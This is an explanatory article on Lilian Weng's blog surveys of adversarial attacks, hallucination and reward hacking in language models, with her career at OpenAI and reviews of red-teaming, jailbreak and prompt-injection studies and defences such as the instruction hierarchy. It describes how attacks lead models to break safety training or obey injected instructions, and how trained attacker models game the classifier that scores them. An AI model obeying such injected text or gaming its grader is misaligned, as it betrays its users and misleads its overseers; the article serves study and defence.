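# Lilian Weng's Essays on Adversarial Attacks, Hallucination and Reward Hacking

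## Lilian Weng, her blog and OpenAI's Safety Systems team

Lilian Weng is a machine-learning researcher who built and led the Safety Systems team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She has also written a technical blog, Lil'Log, since 2017. Between October 2023 and November 2024 she published three long surveys there about ways that large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, go wrong. "Adversarial Attacks on LLMs" (25 October 2023) covers inputs chosen to make a trained model produce output it should not. "Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs" (7 July 2024) covers fabricated output that is not grounded in the training data. "Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning" (28 November 2024) covers systems that earn high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

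For most of that period Weng ran the team responsible for the safe deployment of OpenAI's models. Her career and the rest of the blog only partly support reading the essays as a statement of what the company's safety staff believed or were working on.

### Career and dates

Weng worked in network science and robotics before AI safety. According to *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), a profile by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, she studied information management at Peking University, then went to Indiana University Bloomington for a doctorate on complex networks and the spread of information. She worked as a data scientist at Dropbox and a machine-learning engineer at the lending company Affirm before joining OpenAI in 2018. Her first team there spent two years teaching a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In 2021, as the company turned towards its GPT language models, she helped set up an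 applied AI research group, and after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 she started the Safety Systems team. 新智元 reports that the team had more than 80 members by the time she left.

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Weng, then Head of Safety Systems, to it (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes. Its other technical members included the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security, which suggests that several groups at OpenAI shared responsibility for safety.

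In August 2024 Weng became vice president of research for safety. About three months later she announced that she was leaving, saying that after seven years at OpenAI (a little under seven, counting from 2018) she was ready to explore something new. Press reports that November gave the 15th as her last day. If that date is right, she published the reward hacking essay thirteen days after leaving, though she may well have done some of the reading for it while still in the job. The Next Web later reported that Johannes Heidecke succeeded her as head of Safety Systems.

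Weng later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Weng stepped down in July 2026, citing stress and illness, and OpenAI confirmed within days that she was coming back, according to Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). She now works there on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. She wrote all three essays before taking this job, and none of them for Thinking Machines.

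### What Safety Systems was for

In a recent job advertisement, *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, OpenAI says its Safety Systems team does the various kinds of work that allow the company's best models to be deployed safely in the real world.

In Weng's time, OpenAI divided safety work among three teams. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Safety Systems handled the risks of models already in use, such as those involving user privacy and false information. The Superalignment team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, worked on hypothetical systems with superhuman abilities, and the Preparedness team scored models for catastrophic risks. Safety Systems probably also worked on models before their release. In the opening of the adversarial attacks essay, Weng credits her team with helping to build safe default behaviour into the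 model during alignment, which happens before release.

In a job advertisement from Weng's time, OpenAI described the Safety Reasoning Research sub-team's work as falling between short-term practical projects and long-term research. The sub-team worked on models' ability to reason about safety, values and cultural norms, on moderation models (classifiers that flag harmful text), on quick improvements to policy, and on problems such as election misinformation.

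Later job advertisements, from 2026, describe a wider operation. The Safety Research team's plans by then included evaluations that detect misaligned goals inside a model and new methods for human oversight of long-running tasks. OpenAI was looking for people with experience in RLHF and human-AI collaboration for its Safety Oversight group, and for engineers to build internal tools for the Safety Systems teams, including tools for sensitive areas such as mental health. Program managers tracked safety reviews and tables of risks before each launch. It isn't safe to assume that any of this was true in 2023. Also in 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader and Heidecke left. In August, the company broke up Preparedness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

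System cards, the documents a developer publishes with its models to report their safety tests, are a better guide to the risks OpenAI was checking in Weng's last months at the company. In the August 2024 card for GPT-4o, which can listen and speak as well as read and write, OpenAI reported testing whether the model would imitate a voice without permission, identify a speaker from a recording, attribute sensitive traits to someone based on their speech, reproduce copyrighted material, or produce erotic and violent speech. OpenAI published the first card for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a preview version in September 2024. The tests in that card covered requests for disallowed content, social bias, hallucination and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training teaches it to refuse. In both cards, OpenAI also rated four catastrophic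 risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action by the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The tests OpenAI published while Weng ran Safety Systems thus covered two of her three subjects, jailbreaks and hallucination, though any chatbot developer would have had to test for both.

### How training shapes a model's behaviour

Weng writes for readers who already know how developers train a language model, and the essays are hard to follow without the outline.

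In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Each wrong prediction slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions, tell the truth or refuse dangerous requests. In a March 2021 survey on toxicity, Weng wrote that such models unavoidably acquire toxic behaviour and biases from the internet.

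Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. These might be questions with good answers that people wrote, so that the model learns to respond like an assistant.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually comes next. In reinforcement learning generally, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so as to collect more reward. With a chatbot the difficulty lies in finding the number, since no formula measures how good an answer is. RLHF gets one in three steps:

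1. The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and human raters mark which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these judgments, so that it gives any answer a score. The usual method turns the gap *d* between two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. Training moves the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices as well as they can.
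3. The language model then answers a large number of fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point, because the scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters judged.

In the third step, no person looks at the individual answers. The language model is trained to maximise a second model's estimate of what people would prefer, and that estimate can be systematically wrong. For example, if raters tended to favour long answers, length alone may raise the score. Reward hacking in language models starts from errors of this kind. Adversarial attacks happen after the weights are fixed, when someone searches for an input on which the trained refusals fail. Hallucination has more to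 do with what the model learned in pre-training, and with whether it answers "I don't know" to questions beyond that.

RLHF also depends on the quality of the raters' work. Weng discussed this in a February 2024 post on human data, where she complained of an impression in the field that everyone prefers model work to data work.

### Lil'Log and the form of the essays

That post was one of two that Weng published between the first essay and the second. The other, from April 2024, explains how diffusion models, a technique for generating images, extend to video. It appeared two months after OpenAI had shown its video generator Sora, so work at the company may have influenced it, but it has no evident connection with the work of Safety Systems. The blog was probably not a channel for the team's agenda, since its only posts in those nine months were about data collection and video.

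Weng modestly presents Lil'Log as learning notes and jokes that readers can tell from the grammar mistakes how much ChatGPT has to do with it. In *Become a sponsor to Lilian*, she asks for contributions towards the snacks she eats while writing, addressing both regular readers who learn from the blog and people who find it while looking something up. The older posts are varied, as one would expect from notes. In 2021 and 2022 she covered the mathematics of very wide neural networks, image generation, training on many processors at once, and learning from scarce labelled data.

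The blog has some ties to Weng's employer. Her 2021 post on training large models is the only one to have become an OpenAI publication, after she and a colleague reworked it into a shorter piece for the company's blog. In the adversarial attacks essay, she also greets her team at OpenAI. Still, she is the sole named author of all three essays.

The three essays are surveys, which the blog estimates take between 29 and 37 minutes to read. They mostly summarize what other researchers defined, built or measured, often with a figure from the original paper. The reward hacking essay is typical. It opens with background on reward functions, compares seven overlapping terms from papers of 2016 to 2022, lists examples, sorts the causes, and ends with a short part on mitigations and a list of references.

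Weng gives her own opinions in asides, usually in the first person. Some researchers treat reward tampering (interfering with the mechanism that computes the reward) as a separate kind of misbehaviour, but she counts it as reward hacking. She describes an experiment in which a game-playing program learned to run to the place where a coin had always been, whether or not the coin was still there. She remarks that most real cases will not be so easy to spot. Near the start, she calls for more research on mitigations and hopes to write a separate post about them.

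The strength of the coin experiment as evidence depends on the paper by the researchers who ran it. Weng herself chose to classify reward tampering as a type of reward hacking, and a reader could reject that choice without disputing any result in the essay. The essay also contains small slips, as most notes do. Weng dates a well-known demonstration, in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to 2024, but Ribeiro and colleagues published it in 2016. Important figures are therefore worth checking in the original papers.

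Weng also sometimes revises posts long after publication. Her 2021 introduction to diffusion models has four dated notes marking additions or recommendations, the last from April 2024, so two people who cite the post may have read different versions.

### Who uses the essays

Weng's posts circulate well beyond people who look them up for study. In July 2026 she published one on harness engineering, the design of software that surrounds a model and plans its work, manages its context and stores its results. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described the post as widely referenced within days, and 新智元 presented it as a sign of the job she was about to take. This coverage is evidence of her standing as a writer in 2026, but only indirect evidence about the three earlier essays.

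The reward hacking essay has a section headed "Citation", so scholars can cite it much as they would an article. The significance of a citation depends on what the citing paper takes from the essay. A paper that adopts Weng's definition relies on her judgment, while one that cites her for an experimental result is using a secondary source instead of the study that reported it. Including the essay on a course reading list would mainly endorse it as an explanation.

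Software developers also use the essays as sample text, which involves no judgment of their content. *Agentic RAG* is a programming notebook adapted from a tutorial for LangGraph, a library for building AI agents. It demonstrates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives both the passages and the question to a language model. The notebook downloads the essays on reward hacking and hallucination and the post on video generation to use as its documents. Elsewhere, it fills a search index with ten invented snippets.

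The reward hacking essay also appears in the test files of crewAI, a framework for running groups of AI agents. A copy of the files on Glama, a directory of AI tools, contains a recorded request for the essay's web address and the full page returned, so developers can repeat the test without going online. A long, freely available page with clear headings is convenient for such uses. These programmers knew Lil'Log, or had copied from someone who did, but their choice isn't evidence that they agreed with Weng on reward hacking or had read the whole essay.

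## Adversarial attacks on language models

Weng's October 2023 essay starts with image classifiers, where research on adversarial attacks began. A classifier f gives each input x a label, such as "cat" for a photograph. An adversarial version of the photograph, x_adv, looks the same to a person but gets a different label, so f(x) ≠ f(x_adv). For models that write text, Weng defines an attack as an input that makes the output violate the model's built-in safe behaviour, for example by giving advice on a crime or revealing private information.

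An attack on a text model therefore doesn't have to resemble any harmless input. It counts as an attack because of the output it produces, and Weng points out that judging this output takes human review or a very good classifier.

Weng assumes that the weights are fixed. She also leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and attacks that extract training data or private facts, although she lists leaked training data among the outputs that make an attack successful. Her broadest wording, inputs that trigger undesired output, would cover an innocent question that happens to draw an abusive reply. It seems better to call an input an attack only if someone chose it for its effect. The question would then be an attack when a tester picks it to expose the fault, but if a customer asks it innocently, the abusive reply is an ordinary failure.

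Weng sorts attacks into five families:

- Token manipulation changes a few words of a text, for instance to synonyms, so that a model gets the answer wrong although the meaning stays the same.
- Gradient-based attacks use calculations on the model's own weights to search for an effective input.
- Jailbreak prompting relies on wordings that people find by trial and error.
- In human red-teaming, people attack a model to find its failures, with or without software to help them.
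- In model red-teaming, a second language model does the attacking, sometimes after training for the purpose.

Gradient-based attacks need white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and architecture. The other four work with black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the replies, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. Weng notes that some attacks found on open models also work on closed ones, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial protection. Her list also mixes techniques with attackers. Red-teaming describes a purpose, finding failures before others do, and a human red-teamer may well write jailbreaks to do it.

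Weng covers prompt injection only briefly, under jailbreaks. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024), which Weng co-wrote, separates the two. A jailbreak targets the safety behaviour a model learned in training, while a prompt injection targets an application built on the model. For example, an email assistant might read a message containing a hostile instruction and forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The paper calls this kind of attack indirect injection. In direct injection, the application's own user tries to override the developer's instructions, which is close to jailbreaking.

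Weng's definition does not fit prompt injection well. If an injected instruction makes the model reply in another language, the output breaks no safety rule, but the model has still followed someone other than its user.

### The saddle-point formula

Near the end of the essay Weng turns to defences and presents a formula from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

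min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S, and E is the average over the data. The inner step finds the permitted change that gives the highest loss for each input, and the outer step chooses the weights that minimize the average of those losses. This is called a saddle-point problem because the loss is maximized over δ and minimized over θ.

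The table gives invented losses for two models, two images and two permitted changes.

| | Unchanged | Change 1 | Change 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, image 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Model A, image 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Model B, image 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Model B, image 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training minimizes loss on the unchanged images only, and by that measure model A is better, with an average loss of 0.15 against 0.40 for model B. Model B is better under the saddle-point formula, because its worst-case losses average 0.8 and those of model A average 2.0.

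Because trying every permitted change to an image is infeasible, Mądry and colleagues repeatedly nudged the pixels in whatever direction raised the loss, pulled back any pixel that had moved too far, and trained the network on the result. This search could miss the worst change, but when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, it kept ending at similar losses. This suggests that gradient methods would not find anything much worse.

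On handwritten digits, the network trained this way classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. An ordinarily trained network fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a much simpler attack. Small colour photographs were harder, with 87.3% correct on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack. Ordinary training had reached 95.2% on the unaltered photographs, so training for robustness lowered accuracy somewhat. Robustness also required larger networks, and very small ones trained against strong attacks gave every image the same label.

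### Why the formula fits text poorly

Weng says that the formula was made for classification with continuous inputs and that she includes it because it is neat. She also says that all attack methods are ways of maximising the inner loss, which is a fair description if the loss measures how harmful the reply is. But the formula's value lies in its guarantee that no attack in S succeeds if the loss is small for every change in S, and this guarantee is of little use unless someone can say what S contains.

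For images, limiting how much each pixel may change works reasonably well because a person still sees the same picture, though Mądry and colleagues wanted better measures of similarity. Text has no equivalent limit, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Jailbreaks make the problem worse because the attacker has no reason to stay close to any original text. If S contains every possible prompt, the inner problem is to find the worst prompt in the language, but any smaller S leaves some prompts that a real attacker could send outside the guarantee.

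In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues (2023) propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. One gradient calculation can be enough to fool an image classifier, whereas the text attacks of 2023 needed thousands of model evaluations and sometimes hours on several processors. A limit on computation can be measured, but, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, attackers can do more within it whenever somebody finds a faster search. It also does not restrict a person who thinks of a good jailbreak without running a search.

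### Red-teaming by people and by models

Weng cites a dataset of 38,961 attacks collected by Anthropic and reports that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as their size increased. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 American crowdworkers hold conversations with an assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a reward model on the workers' picks and called its output a harmlessness score. They tested three sizes of model, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, each in a plain version and in three versions with different safety treatments.

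The RLHF models did get harder to attack with size as measured by the harmlessness score, but the researchers had trained those models to maximise that score. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Reviewers who rated a sample of 1,000 conversations also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Their agreement on the five-point scale was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Weng's sentence is accurate about the score, but the study is rather weak evidence that larger RLHF models are safer as judged by the people attacking them.

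The models that were hardest to attack wrote sixteen replies to each prompt and offered the least harmful ones. Ganguli and colleagues thought these models often resisted attacks by being evasive, so their replies may have been less harmful simply because they were less useful.

Because human attackers are expensive, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, the model wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier marked the offensive replies. Half a million questions from the untrained attacker drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. After reinforcement learning with the classifier's verdict as the reward, the rate rose above 40%, but the attacker kept repeating one approach that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

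Weng concludes that there is a trade-off between the success and variety of attacks. She also warns that the attacker can earn reward by exploiting any flaw in the classifier, so training may produce an attack on the classifier instead of the chatbot. This is a case of reward hacking. The 78% figure doesn't show whether the repeated question drew truly offensive replies or replies that the classifier wrongly marked as offensive. Only people reading the replies could tell. Perez and colleagues advise further checks by people or other classifiers when false alarms are common. They consider missed failures the worse problem, since nobody ever sees those.

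Weng also relays an objection to the whole approach, that anyone with a good classifier could use it to block bad replies directly. This is a reasonable point about deployment, but it overlooks what developers can learn from the failures. Perez and colleagues traced some offensive replies to jokes the chatbot was reciting from its training data, which developers could then remove.

### Defences and their costs

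Jain and colleagues tested simple defences on small open models against attack text generated by gradient-based search. The last column of the table shows the win rate on ordinary requests, which is the share of answers that a judge prefers to a reference model's.

| Defence | Model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Vicuna | 79% | 5% | about 10% worse |
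| Paraphrase | Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 15% worse |
| Retokenization | Vicuna | 79% | 52% | win rate 54.4% to 47.6% |
| Retokenization | Guanaco | 95% | 52% | win rate 53.2% to 48.9% |
| Adversarial training | Alpaca | 96% | 95% | win rate 48.5% to 47.4% |

In the paraphrase defence, another model rewrites the prompt before the target model reads it. This brought Vicuna's and Guanaco's compliance with harmful requests almost back down to the rates without an attack, which were 5% and 31%. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack, because paraphrasing can only restore refusals that the model had already learned.

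Retokenization splits words into smaller pieces to disrupt attacks that may depend on an exact sequence of tokens. Weng says it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to 40%, but the measured rate for Guanaco is 52%. The defence also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no attack added from 6% to 11%, presumably because its safety training had used normally split text.

Weng calls adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples of attacks, the strongest defence, but the version Jain and colleagues tested barely worked. Generating fresh attacks during training took too much computation, so they mixed in harmful prompts written by people and taught the model to refuse them. The result is a fair test of that substitute but is little evidence about training on the attacks themselves. They also tried training the model towards refusals and away from harmful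 answers at the same time. Under this second method the model broke down completely, repeating one token over and over, and they reported no attack figures for it. Weng writes that the second method hurt quality a great deal for a tiny drop in attack success, but that drop came from the first method.

They had more success with a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Attack text from a gradient search is often gibberish, and the search methods of the time could not easily produce text that was both fluent and effective. A jailbreak in ordinary sentences would presumably pass such a filter. The filter may also block an odd but harmless prompt, leaving the user without an answer.

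These defences may fail if the attacker adapts to them. With access to the paraphrasing model's weights, Jain and colleagues found an input that made the model reproduce attack text exactly. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn et al. (2023) used another recent defence to show that researchers can easily overestimate robustness without test methods suited to language models.

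### The instruction hierarchy

Weng's team took prompt injection more seriously than her essay had. In a paper from the team six months after the essay, Wallace and colleagues argued that many attacks succeed because models give all text the same authority. They proposed three levels of priority: the developer's system message, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as web pages. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, citing Weng's June 2023 Lil'Log post on AI agents for the analogy.

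The model should still follow a lower-level instruction that is consistent with the higher-level ones, such as a user's request to a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. To teach this, the researchers split requests into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had read the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level text.

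Wallace and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks. The jailbreak result is a little puzzling because, according to the paper's appendix, the testers put the jailbreaks in the system message, where a model following the hierarchy should obey them. The model may have learned to resist any text that looks like an attack, which would also explain why it became worse at answering harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. The researchers expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

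The idea was still in use in 2026, when *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* credited Wallace and colleagues with the first training-based response to the problem. That credit is generous, since Wallace and colleagues cite an earlier method that trained models to ignore instructions in user input. The 2026 paper also notes that three levels are no longer enough, as OpenAI's published rules for its models named five by 2025.

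OpenAI has also kept training models on the instruction hierarchy. In *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026), researchers retrained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. OpenAI lists the model's scores for ordinary ability under the heading "No capability regressions". Those for science and mathematics held steady, but its win rate in chat against the older o1 dropped from 0.71 to 0.66, so its chat responses may have become less useful.

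### Training a model to attack

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses the trade-off between success and variety that Weng had described in the essay. Weng is one of the paper's four authors, and the method of Perez and colleagues is one of its baselines.

The researchers split the generation of attacks into two steps. A language model first wrote many different goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to achieve these goals. It made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attempts unlike its earlier ones. The researchers multiplied the parts of the reward so that originality could not compensate for a near-zero success score. To keep the attacker from varying only the topic, they subtracted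 the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its goal and compared the remainder, which roughly represented style.

The attacks targeted GPT-4 Turbo. In the jailbreak tests, an attacker trained with the method of Perez and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.02. The full new method succeeded 79% of the time, with a score of 0.14. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 but almost never succeeded. The new method also raised the success rate of indirect prompt injection from 2% to 35%. According to the paper, nobody had automated indirect prompt injection this way before.

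The jailbreak success rate was measured with OpenAI's moderation classifier. Under a stricter test of whether the reply met the attacker's specific goal, the multi-step attackers succeeded only 3% of the time. They had mostly ignored their goals and optimized for the classifier's score, although the reward gave both equal weight. Weng had warned of a similar problem. The paper describes reward hacking of the grader as an open problem and also reports large differences between training runs.

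### Robustness in 2026

OpenAI now tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages or files succeeded 3.77% of the time. These are success rates per attempt in OpenAI's own test environments, so they don't measure the chance of a breach in real use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, resists jailbreaks significantly better, including over long tasks.

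Success rates per attempt can mislead because an attacker may try again. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that none of 200 prompt injections worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the latter only to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would have pushed the success rate above 80%. In some scenarios, almost every attempt must therefore have failed, while in others an attempt succeeded early. The average does not show which scenarios were more vulnerable.

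Among later Claude models, Fable 5 was harder to attack in coding than Opus 4.8. Attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed Fable 5's system card. Progress on harmful requests has been less steady. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

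Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that built the models. A partial exception is a prompt injection benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan, but Anthropic itself reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate recorded on it up to then. The companies also use different attackers, environments and numbers of attempts, so OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 0.41% don't show which company's model is harder to attack.

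## Extrinsic hallucination and its causes, detection and reduction

A chatbot can hallucinate in reply to an ordinary question, for example by inventing a court case or a book title, whereas an adversarial attack needs someone looking for the model's weak points. In *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, Weng (2024) notes that people now use "hallucination" for almost any mistake a model makes. She narrows it to fabricated output that neither the prompt nor world knowledge supports.

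Weng divides hallucination into two types. In-context hallucination conflicts with source text in the prompt, as when a summary changes a date. Extrinsic hallucination, the subject of her essay, is not grounded in the pre-training data. Searching that data for every answer is impractical, so Weng treats the data as a proxy for world knowledge and asks whether an outside source can verify the answer. She says a model should be factual and should say when it does not know an answer.

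Models often meet one demand at the expense of the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, tested 13 models on questions drawn from Wikipedia, which the researchers assumed was in the training data. GPT-4o refused only 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong. The largest Llama 3.1 model refused 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. When asked about things that do not exist, such as made-up animals, GPT-4o answered 42% of the questions as if the things were real, and the Llama model 7%.

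### Grounded in the data or true of the world

Weng uses the term "extrinsic hallucination" differently from an earlier survey she cites, in which Ji and colleagues applied it to output that the source text can neither support nor refute. If a summary of a news article adds the mayor's birthplace, which the article never mentions, the survey's definition counts that as an extrinsic hallucination even if the birthplace is correct. Under Weng's definition, a correct birthplace is not one, because world knowledge supports it.

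Weng's step from "grounded in the training data" to "true of the world" is convenient, but an answer can meet either condition without meeting the other. Her essay quotes GPT-3 telling a user that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis, a common false belief that presumably appears many times in its training text. This answer is grounded in the data but false, so it is a hallucination by Weng's working test but not by her first wording. She seems to prefer the working test, because she lists incorrect training data among the causes of hallucination, and faithfully repeating that data would not be a hallucination by the first wording. Bang and colleagues instead count such an answer as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, and want separate benchmarks for the two problems.

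A model can state something true that its training data did not contain. Asked for the birthday of an obscure person, it might guess 4 March and happen to be right. A fact-checker would pass this answer, but Bang and colleagues would call it a hallucination, since they allow hallucinated content to be factual. The guess meets Weng's first demand but not her second, because the model did not know the date and should have said so. The second demand therefore covers some of the cases that her definition stopped covering when she had outputs checked against facts about the world instead of the training data.

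If "grounded in the data" is read strictly, some true statements count as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct sum that nobody had written down. Weng's working test is probably better for a user, who wants to know whether an answer is true. But a developer trying to repair a model needs to know whether it learned an error or made one up, and a test of truth alone can't distinguish the two.

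### New facts in fine-tuning

Besides bad data, Weng discusses one cause at length, which is fine-tuning on facts the model did not learn in pre-training. Her source is Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They first had to find out what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They put each factual question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took the model's single most likely answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness, which makes 170 answers per question. Then they sorted the facts:

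| Category | Model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | most likely answer always correct | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | most likely answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | only random draws ever correct | 17% |
| Unknown | never correct | 36% |

The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of facts and tested them on other questions. The copy trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5% when they stopped training at the best point, and 25.8% when they continued until it had memorised every training example. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so it was getting many facts wrong that the original model had reliably known. A copy trained on MaybeKnown facts barely declined, from 43.6% to 43.2%.

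The model learned Unknown examples slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Accuracy peaked when the model had learned only a few of them, then fell roughly in proportion to the number learned. Weng puts the onset of hallucination too late when she writes that it starts once the model has learned most of the Unknown examples.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were Unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 58.7% of them. It therefore got about 36% of all questions right, down from 43%, and about 22% wrong, down from 57%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

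The study covered one model and short answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in Qwen and Llama models, with accuracy dropping by about 15 percentage points on facts the models had already learned. They concluded that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts that resemble them. When they taught a model facts about invented places with realistic names, it forgot facts about real places, but a million facts about random strings of characters did almost no damage. They therefore disagree with Gekhman and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the model learns a habit of giving ungrounded answers, because in that case it should not matter what the new facts are about.

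When the model was penalised for drifting from the predictions of a copy saved early in fine-tuning, the loss fell to about 2 points and the model still learned the new facts. This is good evidence that the damage is avoidable. It also narrows what the original experiment explains, since fabricated books and court cases probably come more often from facts a model never knew than from facts it has forgotten.

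### Checking long answers fact by fact

A biography of several paragraphs can be mostly right, so marking the whole text true or false is not very informative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. In human evaluation, ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies, and its precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. Weng describes the score as a ratio of supported sentences, but the researchers used a smaller unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

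FActScore measures precision only. An answer with two correct facts gets 100%, however much it leaves out. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) addressed this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant ones, runs several Google searches per fact and decides whether the results support it. The score, F1@K, combines precision with a kind of recall, where K is the number of supported facts that a reader is assumed to want:

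- precision = supported facts / all facts checked
- recall = supported facts / K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts has a precision of 40/50 = 0.80. With K set at 64, its recall is 40/64 = 0.625 and its F1@64 is about 0.70. The two-fact answer that had a perfect FActScore gets about 0.06. With K at 32, the longer answer reaches full recall and its score rises to 0.89, so comparisons between models depend partly on the tester's choice of K.

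Both methods work best on text like biographies. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer object that both methods assume every claim can be proved true or false, which is wrong for much of what people ask chatbots to write.

### Whether SAFE beats human raters

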